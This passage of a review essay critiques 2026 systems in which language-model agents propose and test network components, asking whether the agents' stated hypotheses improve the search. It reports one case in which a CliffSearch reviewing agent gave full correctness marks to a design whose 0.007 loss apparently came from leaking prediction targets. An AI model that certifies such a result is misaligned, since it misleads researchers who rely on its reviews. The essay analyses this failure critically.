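Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, did count. Their system, HypoExplore, designs small image networks and keeps a list of hypotheses about which mechanisms help. In each round it selects an earlier network and a hypothesis, builds a modified network and trains it. Several language-model agents then judge whether the result supports the hypothesis. Each hypothesis starts with a confidence $c$ of 0.5, which changes according to

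$$c \to c + 0.2\,w\,(1 - c) \ \text{ after support}, \qquad c \to c - 0.2\,w\,c \ \text{ after contradiction},$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the evidence.

Each hypothesis is a prediction about whether the modified network will be more or less accurate than the one it came from. The hypotheses were right in 58 per cent of 24 cases when confidence was between 0.25 and 0.5, 65 per cent of 109 cases when it was between 0.5 and 0.75, and 80 per cent of 30 cases when it was higher.

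Koo and colleagues compare these figures with 50 per cent, the success rate of a coin toss. A better baseline is to predict an improvement every time, which would be right about 62 per cent of the time, judging by a separate count of 264 applications of hypotheses. The predictions were right about 67 per cent of the time across the three confidence levels, which is hardly better. Only the most confident group is noticeably above the baseline, by about two standard errors.

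The predictions also test very little of each hypothesis. The hypothesis behind the best network is that a few learned vectors, which collect information from the whole image and send it back, make the network rely less on texture. Higher accuracy would fit that explanation, but also many others, such as a benefit from the extra weights. Three results supported this hypothesis and two went against it, giving a confidence of 0.601, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.7 for a confirmed hypothesis. Of the 117 hypotheses, the system refuted only three and left 95 undecided.

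Other researchers have asked language models to predict the results of experiments without running a search. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models chose the better of two machine-learning solutions more often than chance, but far from perfectly. For research ideas, models fine-tuned on past outcomes did best. Even imperfect forecasts can save computation, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies them as a way to decide which experiments are worth running.

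In a stricter system, each proposal must specify a result that would count against it. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave sixteen copies of the language model GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. After each experiment, the copy that proposed it reviews its own hypothesis. The team trained 63 candidates, but the paper does not report how often the hypotheses survived.

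It does describe one sequence of reasons in detail. An agent added a vector to the matrix memory of Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent descendant of DeltaNet, so that part of the memory returns the same value for every query. A later version corrected the matrix first and then used the vector to correct the remaining error, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Another agent argued from this result that the vector should be corrected first. Reversing the order produced the best design of the search, Context-First DeltaNet.

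At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design lowered perplexity on WikiText from 16.05 to 15.74 and raised the average on common-sense tests from 52.7 to 54.5. Liu and colleagues gave all models the same total number of calculations, which is fairer than giving them equal amounts of text. The gain in retrieval nearly vanished at this size. During the search, retrieval accuracy had risen from 28.9 to 50.0 per cent on a small, easier-to-score test. On the full test, it rose from 25.8 to 29.8 per cent at 150 million parameters and from 66.9 to 67.3 per cent at 1.3 billion. The comparison did not include any of ASI-Arch's 105 designs.

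### Searching with and without a written theory

The most direct way to test whether reasons help a search is to remove them, and *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing so. The system evolves a population of eight candidates for three generations, using language models to combine, repair and review them. In one mode, each candidate consists of code and a written theory, and in the other the theory is empty. Both modes keep a short summary of the design, so neither removes the reasons completely.

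The table shows the validation loss of the best new candidate that passed review in each search. Every search tested its candidates by training small language models on Shakespeare. The last row concerns hyper-connections, which replace a Transformer's single shortcut with several parallel ones and a rule for mixing them.

| Search | With written theory | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizers, short instructions | 1.778 | 1.766 |
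| Optimizers, detailed instructions | 2.873 | 3.763 |
| Hyper-connections | 1.693 | 0.007 |

For optimizers, the theory made almost no difference with short instructions and seemed to help with detailed ones. Since each figure comes from a single search, chance could explain both results. The gains over existing optimizers are also uncertain. Adam had a loss of 2.442, but small models can reach about 1.5 on this text, so the model trained with Adam was probably overfitting after 10,000 steps. Mroueh and colleagues did not tune the settings for each optimizer, so a new one could have had a lower loss only because it learned more slowly.

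The result of 0.007 for hyper-connections is almost certainly an error, because it means that the network gave the correct next character of unfamiliar text a probability of about 99.3 per cent. The most likely cause is that the new module gives the network access to the characters it is supposed to predict. Mroueh and colleagues call the result a breakthrough, and the reviewing agent gave the design full marks for correctness. ASI-Arch guards against this problem by discarding any candidate whose training loss is more than 10 per cent below the baseline.

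Koo and colleagues tested HypoExplore without hypotheses. It improved faster at first but levelled off well below the full system's 94.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. This version also lacked the record of what had worked and chose its starting networks differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the hypotheses. Liu and colleagues erased each agent's private notes between rounds but let all agents see the shared results and lessons. The best score, an average of scaled improvements over the baseline, fell from 1.04 to 0.56. This suggests that a record of earlier reasoning can help, although they ran only one search with the notes kept and one with them erased.

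Language models searching for optimizers have produced further gains, but these searches did not measure how much the models' reasons helped. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent ran more than 40 experiments on Muon, changing one variable at a time, which makes it easier to see what caused each result. Its best version had about 5 per cent lower perplexity than Muon in a model of 124 million parameters, but needed twice as much optimizer memory. *OPTScientist* (2026) reports a new optimizer that beats Muon on its own benchmark. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that optimizers found in small tests may not work as well in full-scale training. The advantages of Lion and Muon both shrank in later comparisons, so the warning applies to these gains as well.

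### Late and borrowed reasons

Even a reason written before a component is tested may have played no part in producing the proposal. ASI-Arch instructs the Researcher to write the code before the motivation. The motivation can still count as a prediction, because nobody knows the result yet, but it may only be a plausible description of the existing code. One could check by giving the model a different reason and seeing whether it writes different code. The papers on ASI-Arch, HypoExplore and CliffSearch report no such check.

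A model may also repeat published ideas. Its training text probably includes the papers on Swish, GELU and Lion, with their results and explanations. A prediction that a smooth function with a dip will beat ReLU is not novel, even if the exact formula is new. The comment on GELUSine, for example, lists GELU's smoothness as an advantage and says that non-monotonic wiggles may help training escape local minima. Earlier experiments gave little support to the idea that non-monotonicity makes Swish better. Similarly, one of CliffSearch's best optimizers adjusts momentum according to a cosine similarity, which resembles AddSign's comparison of signs.

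A wrong reason may still help a search find a better component. GELU-Sinc and batch normalization both support this. Batch normalization's inventors designed a useful layer around an explanation that later failed. A reason can help just by leading the model to try something different or to continue one line of work for several rounds.

To separate these effects from the content of the reasons, researchers could keep the whole system and its memory but attach each stored reason to the wrong component. If the search did equally well, the content would not matter. To test whether a reason is correct, they need a prediction more specific than higher accuracy. For instance, Koo and colleagues' hypothesis about texture implies that the added vectors should help most on images whose texture is misleading, which anyone with the trained networks could check.
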